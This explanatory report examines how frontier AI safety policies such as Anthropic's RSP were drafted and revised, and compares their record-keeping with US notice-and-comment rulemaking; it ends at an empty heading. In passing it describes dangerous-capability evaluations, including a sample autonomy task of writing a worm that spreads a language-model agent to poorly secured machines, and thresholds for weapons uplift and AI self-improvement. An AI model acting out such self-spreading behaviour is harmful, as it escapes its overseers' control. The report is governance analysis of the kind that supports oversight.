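# Beta versions, feedback requests and outside input in drafting frontier AI safety policies

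## What frontier AI safety policies are and why their drafting history matters

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its strongest models for and how it will respond to particular results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In this report, "safety policy" refers to any document of this kind.

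METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals until late 2023, credits itself with introducing the idea of frontier AI safety policies that year. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts the contents of twelve published policies into nine components. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections or stop. All twelve contain safeguards against misuse of a released model, and eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the files a thief would need to run it. Other components concern how and when to test, when to halt, and who oversees the process. All twelve policies also include some provision for their own revision.

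### A threshold, a test and a safeguard

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic tests for this before release. In September 2026 it published the results for a new model in a system card, the testing report that accompanies a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the next threshold, where it could replace the rare experts needed to design a novel weapon.

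The result determines the safeguards. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, and security controls against theft. It also plans to keep trying to break its own defenses. So the public got the model as Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Only vetted people and organizations got direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions.

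Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures. In February 2026 it made that commitment conditional. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it commits to delay only in certain scenarios, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that a developer who pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI's requirements depend on the severity of the risk. It requires safeguards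 before deployment at a "High" threshold, and during development too at a "Critical" one, whether or not it plans a release.

### First versions and current ones

Anthropic published Version 1.0 of its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a Preparedness Framework marked "Beta". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish such documents. A larger group of companies followed around February 2025. In the March 2025 edition of its survey, METR listed policies from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, the Emirati company G42 and Elon Musk's xAI, whose text was a draft dated 20 February. Policies from Magic, a small coding company, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, brought the total to twelve.

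None of the first three texts is still in force at the end of 2026. Anthropic's current version is 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, its fifth in under five months. OpenAI had moved to Version 2 by December 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that version in August 2026. OpenAI kept using the framework in the meantime. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had given that designation. By December 2025, Google DeepMind had reached Version 3.0 and xAI had dropped the word "draft" from its policy's title.

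### Who needs to know what a provision was meant to do

The people who apply a safety policy run into its ambiguities first. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Some of the calls from the first year are public. In its online log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its staff had replaced the placeholder tasks that Version 1.0 specified for testing a model's autonomy. They thought the new tests better measured the stated benchmark, tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. But one could also read the old text as requiring a formal change to the policy before anyone swapped the tasks. The staff did the right thing if the drafters had cared mainly about the benchmark, but got around a control if the drafters had wanted to stop the company from changing its tests without a formal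 decision. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity by rewriting the text.

Outside reviewers who compare the old text with the new one have to judge whether the company has adapted its policy or retreated from it. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six, which appears to loosen the policy. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing well, a reason reviewers can at least dispute. In the same update, it admitted that its latest evaluations had run three days over the old limit. To settle the question, reviewers would also want to know why the drafters chose three months in 2023. If the drafters expected dangerous abilities to appear that fast, the longer interval gives up much more than if they only wanted a round number to start with.

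In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and concluded that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without change logs and reasons for the changes. They also found much discretionary language, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", around decisions as serious as pausing development. Drafting history would be most useful for clauses like these, though it might show that the drafters never meant anything firmer.

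These policies now matter to regulators too, because California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, so regulators may enforce a different text from the one outsiders have been following since 2023.

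Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on one phrase. Version 3.0 described the threshold partly in terms of AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These are very different, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that it meant the rate of progress. The current version gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, making progress ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, making progress 81-fold.

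Three months later Anthropic revised the threshold again. People had asked whether a model would cross it if overall progress were steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company said no, because a steady or slowing pace could be good reason to expect progress to continue as before rather than speed up. It added that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and that this had been hard to define in measurable terms.

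By November 2026, Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, read the July text as describing a threshold that Anthropic had already crossed. Anthropic itself had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Much of this disagreement is probably about measurement, but some of it may be about what the drafters intended the wording to cover. Whether a model has crossed the threshold matters because once Anthropic concludes that it has, the company must obtain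 an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model, and its conditional promises to delay can apply.

### Drafting record and record of intent

The drafting record of a safety policy consists of all the surviving drafts, comments, advice, replies and stated reasons from its writing. The record of intent is the part that shows what the drafters meant a provision to do and why they chose it. A long drafting record can contain very little about intent. For example, Anthropic publishes redlines, copies with the changes marked, for several of its revisions, and these show exactly which words changed but not why. The July remark about recursive self-improvement, though only one sentence in a changelog, is a record of intent.

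Drafting history matters even when a company can amend an unclear clause within weeks, as Anthropic did in April. An amendment establishes what the company means now, but anyone checking whether it kept a promise made in 2023 needs to know what the promise meant then. A later clarification is weaker evidence of that, because the people writing it already know which reading suits them.

A reader of these documents may want to know what the text said, why it said it, or who influenced it, and answering one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others. For example, the weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it in March 2025, included a baseline. The company would compare what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. In Version 3.4, the entry for known weapons has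 no baseline, although the next entry, for novel weapons, still has a footnote referring to the best AI models of 2023. A reader can easily establish what the policy said by comparing the two texts.

The changelog has no entry on why the baseline was not repeated. The drafters may have thought it too obvious, or they may have wanted to compare each new model with whatever is already available, which would make the threshold harder to reach every year as attackers' existing tools improve. For Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, the changelog refers readers to a post in which Anthropic said it would discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes". The changelog does not name anyone who influenced the wording. For the April clarification, Anthropic published both the change and the reason for it, but credited only "readers".

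Outsiders could influence the drafting of these policies in four ways. Evaluation organizations such as METR advised developers on what to test for and what to commit to. Governments pressed developers to write and publish safety policies. Some developers released a first version labeled beta or draft, signaling that they expected to change it. Some asked for comments, in public or in private.

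## How notice-and-comment rulemaking produces a public record

When a US agency writes a binding rule, it usually has to leave a public record of how it did so. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, in a section now numbered 5 U.S.C. 553. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, answers the significant ones, and publishes the final rule with its reasons.

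It is more useful to compare agencies and AI companies on the records they produce than on how much say they give the public. The second comparison would be unfair because nothing obliges a company to write its safety policy through notice and comment. American courts have argued for about eighty years over what an agency must write down so that outsiders can check its reasoning, and people reading a company's old safety policy want much the same information.

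### The steps and the documents they create

The process starts with a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as printed by the National Archives, requires the notice to cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the subjects it covers. An agency could satisfy the statute without publishing any draft wording, though agencies usually print the full draft with a long explanation. The notice is a lasting record because it is published in an official journal with a date and a page number, and the agency cannot quietly edit it afterward. In October 2026, agencies published 139 proposed rules and 234 final ones, according to *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Leahey 2026).

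The agency also keeps a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, the evidence behind it and the comments. Section 553 does not mention dockets, but some other statutes do, including the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Law Reporter (1982) summarizes a case in which a court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had violated that act by omitting from the docket the material explaining an eligibility test for smelters. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that the record for every rulemaking generally include any relevant document that a responsible official reviewed for its possible significance, even if the official disagreed with it or the agency did not rely on it. ACUS wanted to create a body of material "to which the agency and others may refer in the future".

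During the comment period, anyone interested may submit written data, views or arguments. Section 553 sets no minimum length for this period. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, explains that people can comment through regulations.gov and sometimes by mail, fax or email. The comments go into the docket, usually with a name and a date. When the Supreme Court reviewed an air pollution rule in 2024, the justices could still cite a letter from Missouri's environmental regulator by its date, 17 June 2022, and page numbers.

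The statute only requires the agency to consider the comments it receives, but courts expect it to respond to significant ones, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*. The agency publishes its responses in the explanation that precedes the final rule, in a separate document, or in both. That explanation also serves as the "concise general statement" of basis and purpose that section 553 requires, though after decades of litigation most of these statements are long. The agency publishes the rule under its own name, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect.

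People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. Judges work mainly from the record the agency compiled, and they can block or strike down a rule that the agency did not reasonably explain. This is probably the main reason the documents are so detailed. An agency may lose its rule if it ignores a serious objection, but a company that does so while drafting its safety policy faces no comparable penalty.

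### One emissions limit and two objections to it

In 1971 EPA limited the dust that new cement kilns could emit to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln, averaged over two hours. It proposed the standard on 3 August and adopted it on 16 December. Manufacturers sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, traced the standard's drafting history in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), reproduced on the legal website Justia.

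The manufacturers objected that EPA had been harder on them than on other industries. They could emit 0.03 grains of dust per cubic foot of exhaust gas, while power plants could emit 0.10 and incinerators 0.08. EPA replied in March 1972 that the difference was "attributable to the superior technology available therefor". Fabric filters worked on cement kilns, and nobody had yet applied them to coal-fired steam generators or incinerators. The court accepted this but remarked that EPA had not explained which features of the industries might account for the difference.

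EPA's reply makes it fairly clear that the agency based the 0.30-pound limit on what the available filters could do. Without the reply, a reader might take the number for the level at which dust becomes harmful, or for a compromise between EPA and the industry. The reason for the limit would matter to anyone who later had to decide whether better filters called for a tighter one. However, EPA wrote the reply three months after adopting the rule and with a lawsuit pending, so it is weaker evidence of the agency's intent than an explanation from the previous August would have been.

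The other objection concerned EPA's data, which came partly from tests at working plants. During the comment period, the manufacturers saw only a brief summary of the results. They got the details in April 1972, four months after the rule was final. One cement company gave them to an engineer, Ralph Striker, who concluded that inaccurate sampling had spoiled the tests at a plant in Pennsylvania. EPA had reported 0.202 pounds per ton for one test, but Striker put the correct figure near 0.404, well over the limit.

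The court sent the matter back so that EPA could consider Striker's analysis. EPA added the analysis to the record but did not reply to it, so the court sent the rule back again. It held that an agency should generally disclose the basis for a proposed rule when it issues the proposal, because otherwise the agency might rely on data that only it has seen. But the court required an agency to answer a criticism only if the commenter showed why the alleged mistake could have affected the result.

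This duty to disclose data is contested, since section 553 does not mention it. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, wrote in 2008 that the duty had a shaky legal foundation. But without it, the Striker dispute could not have happened during the comment period, because outsiders would not have had the numbers to check.

### Reasons given at the time

EPA's lawyers had also tried to change the agency's reasons. In their brief they denied that the plant tests were the primary basis for the limit, although EPA had said they were when it published both the proposed and the final rule. The court refused to accept new reasons from counsel. The principle goes back to *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds that the record shows the agency acted on, even if the agency might have made other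 findings that would have justified the order.

Courts are more lenient with other institutions. Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a correct judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons. An agency does not get this latitude, so it has to write down its reasons before it knows which ones it will need to defend its decision in court.

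The agency's reasons also have to be good enough. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court required a rational connection between the facts an agency found and the choice it made, and held that an agency may not ignore an important aspect of the problem. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Court applied that standard to an agency's response to comments.

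In April 2022, EPA proposed a single plan to reduce ozone-forming pollution that drifts across state borders. The plan covered 23 states whose own plans EPA intended to reject, and three others. To decide how much each state had to do, EPA looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which more spending upwind would bring very little further improvement downwind. It then asked all the covered states to adopt the measures available up to that cost.

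Commenters warned that EPA might not be able to keep all those states in the plan, since many thought its rejections of the state plans were unlawful. They argued that if some states dropped out, EPA would have to redo its assessment and take comments on the new one. States differ in their industries and existing controls, so the knee in the curve might move. Courts put 12 of the rejections on hold, some before EPA issued its final rule. EPA responded in that rule with a severability clause, under which the plan would continue unchanged for the remaining states if any dropped out.

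Five justices thought this sidestepped the question. Justice Gorsuch wrote that there might be some explanation for why the number of states made no difference, but "it does not appear in the final rule" (Roll Call, *Supreme Court blocks EPA's cross-state air pollution plan*, 2024). The Court suspended the rule for the challengers while their case continued. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, said the decision was based on an alleged procedural error that "likely had no impact on the plan" (Howe, *Supreme Court blocks EPA's 'Good Neighbor' air pollution rule*, 2024). The Food and Drug Law Institute's commentary, *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, also stresses that the majority never found EPA's cost analysis wrong.

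Barrett may well have been right that a better answer would have left the plan as it was, but the lack of one makes it harder to tell what EPA meant. By the time of oral argument, the plan covered only 11 states. The severability clause shows what EPA wanted to happen if states left, but not whether EPA had concluded that the same measures still made sense for so few or had never checked.

### Changes after the proposal, and private conversations

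Commenting would be pointless if the agency could not change its draft. In a case about EPA regulations, the First Circuit (1979) held that an agency need not open a new round of comments merely because the final rule differs from the proposed one. The usual limit is that the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people who read the draft should have been able to anticipate the change and comment on it. To defend a change, the agency therefore needs to be able to trace it from the draft wording, through the comments, to the final text.

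Software can now do some of this tracing. Leahey uses a database that splits rules into individual duties and matches proposals to final rules. One pair, completed in October 2026, concerns a Coast Guard security zone in Los Angeles Harbor. The proposal contained one duty, which reappeared in the final rule. Like Anthropic's redlines, these matches don't include the reasons for any changes, so readers have to find those in other documents.

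Private conversations are harder to trace. In *HBO v. FCC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit objected to private lobbying of the commissioners who were writing cable television rules. It said officials should avoid such discussions once a proposal was out, and should put any that occurred on the public file. The same court was more permissive in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), which concerned pollution standards for coal-fired power plants. It allowed EPA officials to meet interested parties even after the comment period, as long as they put information of central relevance in the docket. But it did not require EPA to docket a meeting with the President, because the agency had justified the rule on other material in the record.

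A docket can satisfy a court and still omit the conversation that changed an official's mind. In 2026 ACUS adopted a recommendation on which communications between agencies belong in the public docket, according to the notice on Bureauify.

### Weaknesses of the procedure

The logical outgrowth test gives agencies a reason to settle the text early, since a large change after the proposal may force them to repeat notice and comment. The political scientist William West argued in 2004 that much of the real bargaining over a rule happens before the agency proposes it. If so, the docket covers the later and less important part of the drafting.

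Even after an agency publishes a proposal, some commenters seem to have more influence than others. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes agencies made to about 30 rules between 1994 and 2001. Agencies tended to move their final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what others wanted. This does not prove that business comments caused the changes. Companies may have had better information, or asked for things the agency already intended to do. Separating these explanations would require records of the agencies' internal deliberations, which are mostly not in the docket.

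The number of comments on a proposed rule is a poor guide to their influence. Among the rules GAO reviewed, the number ranged from one to more than 120,000. An agency must reply to comments that raise a significant point, regardless of how many people make it. It can therefore answer thousands of identical letters in one paragraph, and a single engineer's calculation can be enough to delay a rule.

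Agencies also write their reasons knowing that judges will read them. In 1943, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's reasoning in the *Chenery* case. The Commission then "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as the Court put it when the case returned in 1947, and this time the justices upheld the order. The new reasons may have been sincere, but the case shows the risk of inferring intent from a rulemaking record. The record contains the reasons the agency was prepared to defend, and its staff may have had others.

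#### Rules that skip the procedure

Section 553 exempts several kinds of text from notice and comment, including interpretive rules, general statements of policy, and rules about grants, loans, benefits or contracts. A company's safety policy arguably resembles a general statement of policy more than a binding rule, so an agency that issued something similar might not have to invite comments.

An agency can also skip the proposal if it finds "good cause", meaning that the usual steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often do this by issuing an interim final rule and inviting comments after it takes effect. They can also issue a direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone sends an adverse comment. Among 1,177 major rules (those with large economic effects) from January 2013 to January 2025, GAO identified 128 that agencies had issued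 as interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal. Fifty-five of the 128 responded to the COVID-19 pandemic.

Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules. They asked for comments on 115 of the 116 and received some on 109. But they followed only 52 with a later final rule, and in 49 of those they documented how they had considered the comments. The other 64 had no later final rule in which the agency could have replied, so their dockets may contain many objections that the agency never answered.

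Since January 2025 the Trump administration has relied on the exemptions in new ways. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) examined roughly 600 final rules that six agencies issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025, and found that 182 of them, about 30%, had bypassed notice and comment. An advocacy group, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), published the count. Some of the 182 were probably routine rules with a valid exemption. The figure is also not comparable with GAO's, which covers only major rules of two types.

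Hart-Curran and Kranz describe how the Department of Health and Human Services abandoned a policy, dating from 1971, of inviting comments on grant and benefit rules even when the statute exempted them. In December 2025 the Justice Department used the same exemption to remove parts of its civil rights regulations, with no comment period before or after. The Energy Department repealed a definition of "showerhead" in April 2025, a week after the President ordered it to. It explained only that it was complying with the order, so the rule shows who wanted the change but not what the department thought of it.

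The President told agencies that they need not seek public input when repealing rules they believe conflict with ten Supreme Court precedents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*. An October 2025 memorandum encouraged agencies to use the good cause exception to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. By mid-2026, however, Hart-Curran and Kranz had not seen agencies rely widely on this argument.

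Courts have resisted some of these moves. In 2026 a district court threw out parts of a rule that curtailed immigration appeals, rejecting the government's claim that they fell under the exemptions for internal procedure and foreign affairs. The government has appealed. But an agency can also replace a challenged rule before a court decides the case. In July 2025 EPA used interim final rules to delay emissions deadlines for the oil and gas industry and for steel plants. That December it replaced both with final rules issued after comments, and the D.C. Circuit later dismissed the challenges to both interim rules as moot. In the steel case, decided in July 2026, the judges reasoned that they could no longer provide meaningful relief even if EPA had lacked good cause.

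### Six features of a usable record

A company could keep a good drafting record without a statute, a court or even a public comment period. What a later reader needs from the steps above comes down to six features:

1. A preserved, dated draft. Agencies publish theirs in the Federal Register. If a company keeps only the final text, outsiders cannot tell what its drafters changed.
2. Preserved and attributed inputs. These include comments, test data and private advice, with the names of the people or organizations that supplied them. As ACUS recommends for agencies, the advice that the drafters rejected should be there too.
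3. Stated reasons. They should come from the time of adoption and address particular provisions, as the EPA reply on fabric filters addressed the cement limit.
4. Answers to significant objections. An answer has to deal with the objection itself, which EPA's severability clause failed to do.
5. A traceable path from draft to final text. For each material change, a reader should be able to find the comment, evidence or argument that led to it.
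6. Adoption by an identified body. Drafters, advisers and executives may have understood a clause differently, so a reader needs to know who had the authority to approve the text and whether the stated reasons are theirs.

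## Advice from evaluation organizations

Anthropic took the idea for its first safety policy from ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. They were developing the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy." ARC Evals, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), also studied whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles.

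ARC Evals explained the idea on 26 September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a web page now published by METR. It credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. ARC Evals hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a promise to stop if tests found dangerous capabilities, even though they disagreed about how soon those capabilities would appear. ARC Evals expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, after which third parties would compare and criticize the policies.

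Anthropic had published its policy a week earlier, on 19 September. That same day, ARC Evals announced that it would become an organization separate from ARC, according to METR's list of its old posts.

### What Anthropic's acknowledgements cover

Anthropic said at the start of Version 1.0 that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of government proposals in the UK, EU and US. It thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" on the commitments. This acknowledgment might apply to any commitment in the document, so it reveals little about ARC Evals' influence on a particular one. Elsewhere, Anthropic gave more specific credit for its autonomy tests and security measures.

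Anthropic developed the autonomy tests in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. The five sample tasks included writing a worm that would spread a language-model agent to poorly secured machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic counted one success in ten as a pass because it thought developers could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher, and it set the threshold at 50% to leave a safety margin. It allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt because eight hours of an expert's time cost roughly that much. It is unclear which of these numbers came from ARC Evals.

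In the same appendix, Anthropic called these tasks placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially", and planned to consult ARC on keeping their difficulty at two to eight hours of expert work. This suggests that the drafters cared more about the difficulty than about the particular tasks. However, Anthropic required a formal update to the policy if a model triggered a test and the company then decided to replace the test because it was too cautious. Anthropic did not say whether staff also needed a formal update to replace a test that no model had triggered.

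For the security measures, Anthropic consulted Sella Nevo of RAND, a research organization, and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, and said that its summary of the measures drew on their forthcoming RAND report on protecting model weights. This is the most useful of the credits, because readers could compare the policy with the report once RAND published it. For biological weapons, Anthropic mentioned only unnamed "world-class biosecurity experts", whose main work on the threshold was still to come.

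Many important provisions have no named adviser:

- the commitment to pause training when safeguards are not ready
- the schedule of tests, which Anthropic would run every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved)
- the sixfold safety buffer between the level that triggers a test and the level that is actually dangerous
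- the rule that the board must approve changes to the policy
- the requirement to keep records of a more dangerous model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days

Anthropic explained some of these choices. It made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue while its staff ran the tests. It tested every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can make a model more capable even if nobody trains a bigger one. That second reason explains why the drafters wanted a time limit as well as a compute limit, but not why they chose three months over six.

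Anthropic thanked ARC Evals more generously in the post announcing the policy. It credited the group with originating the framework that "inspired our approach" and said its expertise was instrumental in designing "our evaluation procedures". That phrase could mean just the autonomy tests, mentioned in the previous sentence, or the whole testing schedule. If it means the schedule, people at METR may know why Anthropic chose the three-month interval that it abandoned in October 2024.

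### Comparing Version 1.0 with the ARC Evals page

ARC Evals listed five components of a good policy and linked to a longer guide with sample language for each. All five have counterparts in Version 1.0.

| Component | What ARC Evals asked | What Anthropic had adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which specific observations would show that it is unsafe to continue? | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or success on half the autonomy tasks |
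| Protections | Which protective measures are necessary to contain the risks? | Separate lists of measures to complete before training a model at the next safety level and before deploying it |
| Evaluation | How will the developer promptly catch early warning signs? | Tests every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute, designed to trigger early |
| Response | Is the developer prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly? | A pause in training until the protections are in place, or until analysis shows that the test was too cautious |
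| Accountability | How can others verify compliance and criticize the policy, and what prevents rushed or opaque changes? | Board approval of changes, quarterly internal reports, and publication of test results where possible |

The two texts are especially close on protections. ARC Evals gave the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that could not stop users from getting that help would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. A developer that could not prevent theft of the weights would have to avoid building more models with the same ability. Anthropic's policy also distinguishes between misuse and theft. Its "containment measures" mostly concern theft and apply before training, while its "deployment measures" concern misuse and cover both internal and external use.

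The two texts differ more on limits and accountability. ARC Evals asked for specific observations, but Anthropic had not yet decided which capabilities would count as a substantial increase in misuse risk. ARC Evals also wanted opportunities for outside critique. Anthropic welcomed input from other groups, but it mentioned external audits only in a tentative sketch of what a later safety level might require. Anthropic's system of AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on US rules for handling dangerous pathogens, is not among ARC Evals' five components. Both texts allow for looser limits if reckless rivals race ahead, but on different terms.

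The similarity shows that ARC Evals and Anthropic had much the same design in mind in September 2023, but not who thought of which part. ARC Evals published its page a week after the policy and cited an Anthropic post on responsible scaling, so it could have borrowed from Anthropic. Both could also have drawn on earlier private drafts. Anthropic's acknowledgement is better evidence of influence than the similarity, because it described the ARC Evals framework as already under development when the policy came out.

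Even if the general idea clearly came from ARC Evals, the origin of a particular clause may still be unclear. ARC Evals may have proposed the pause commitment as Anthropic adopted it, or it may have asked for something stronger. The differences are just as hard to interpret, since Anthropic may have rejected a request for external audits or never received one. A draft from before 19 September with ARC Evals' comments would answer these questions, but neither organization appears to have published one.

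### How METR revised its own page

ARC Evals kept a better record of changes to its own page. When it edited the page on 26 October 2023, it added a dated note linking to the original. In a footnote to one of the revised paragraphs, it explained that some readers had worried others might think ARC Evals was presenting these policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause. The revised paragraph says that ARC Evals does not intend the policies to replace regulation "now or in the future". The footnote adds that views on these matters varied within the organization, and links to statements by Christiano and by Beth Barnes of ARC Evals.

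A reader can therefore find the old wording, the new wording and the objection that led to the change, but not the names of the objectors. METR also kept the original August 2024 edition of its survey of safety policies available when it updated the survey that November. A developer could do the same for its safety policy with a footnote and a link.

### Advice to other developers

The Emirati company G42 says it built its safety policy "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". This statement doesn't specify which provisions the two organizations worked on or whether G42 rejected any of their suggestions.

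The evidence that METR advised the largest developers is less direct. ARC Evals wrote in 2023 that it had been consulting with "several parties" on responsible scaling policies. On its current website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. These partnerships don't establish that METR advised the companies on their policies, because an evaluator can test a company's models without commenting on a draft policy.

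A company can also use METR's ideas without contacting it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, with example language and placeholders. METR drew mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but also on its own survey of existing policies. It released the template into the public domain, so companies may copy it without giving credit.

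A template like this could make it easier to reconstruct how a company drafted its policy, since readers can compare the policy with a dated public text and see what the company changed. METR warns that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal policy, so copied wording is not necessarily METR's recommendation. The EU code might be a better place to start looking for the purpose of a copied clause.

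### Payment and independence

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does use developers' models for free ("significant free tokens") in its evaluations, research and engineering. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to assist the European AI Office. In a forum post on METR's behalf, elizabethbarnes adds that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff.

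Some evaluation organizations accept payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as in more established industries. Apollo generally asks clients for the market rate. It refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's result and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

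An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still have other reasons to go easy on it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to be as independent as an accountant conducting an audit, and also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways to do good.

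Anthropic defines independence mostly in terms of money and control. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Having advised a company on its safety policy involves neither equity nor this kind of dependence.

The evaluators' own standard may miss past advice too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page. AEF-1's employment question asks whether anyone working on an evaluation *simultaneously* works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. For example, during METR's assessment of Anthropic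 in autumn 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks, but could still correctly answer "No" to the question.

Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. Bak-Coleman cites *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Anthropic published Version 1.0 about 37 months before METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, and ARC Evals had given its advice earlier. The advice would fall within the 48-month period unless ARC Evals gave it more than about 11 months before publication, although a journal might not count apparently unpaid advice as a competing interest at all.

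### Whether an adviser can judge the policy

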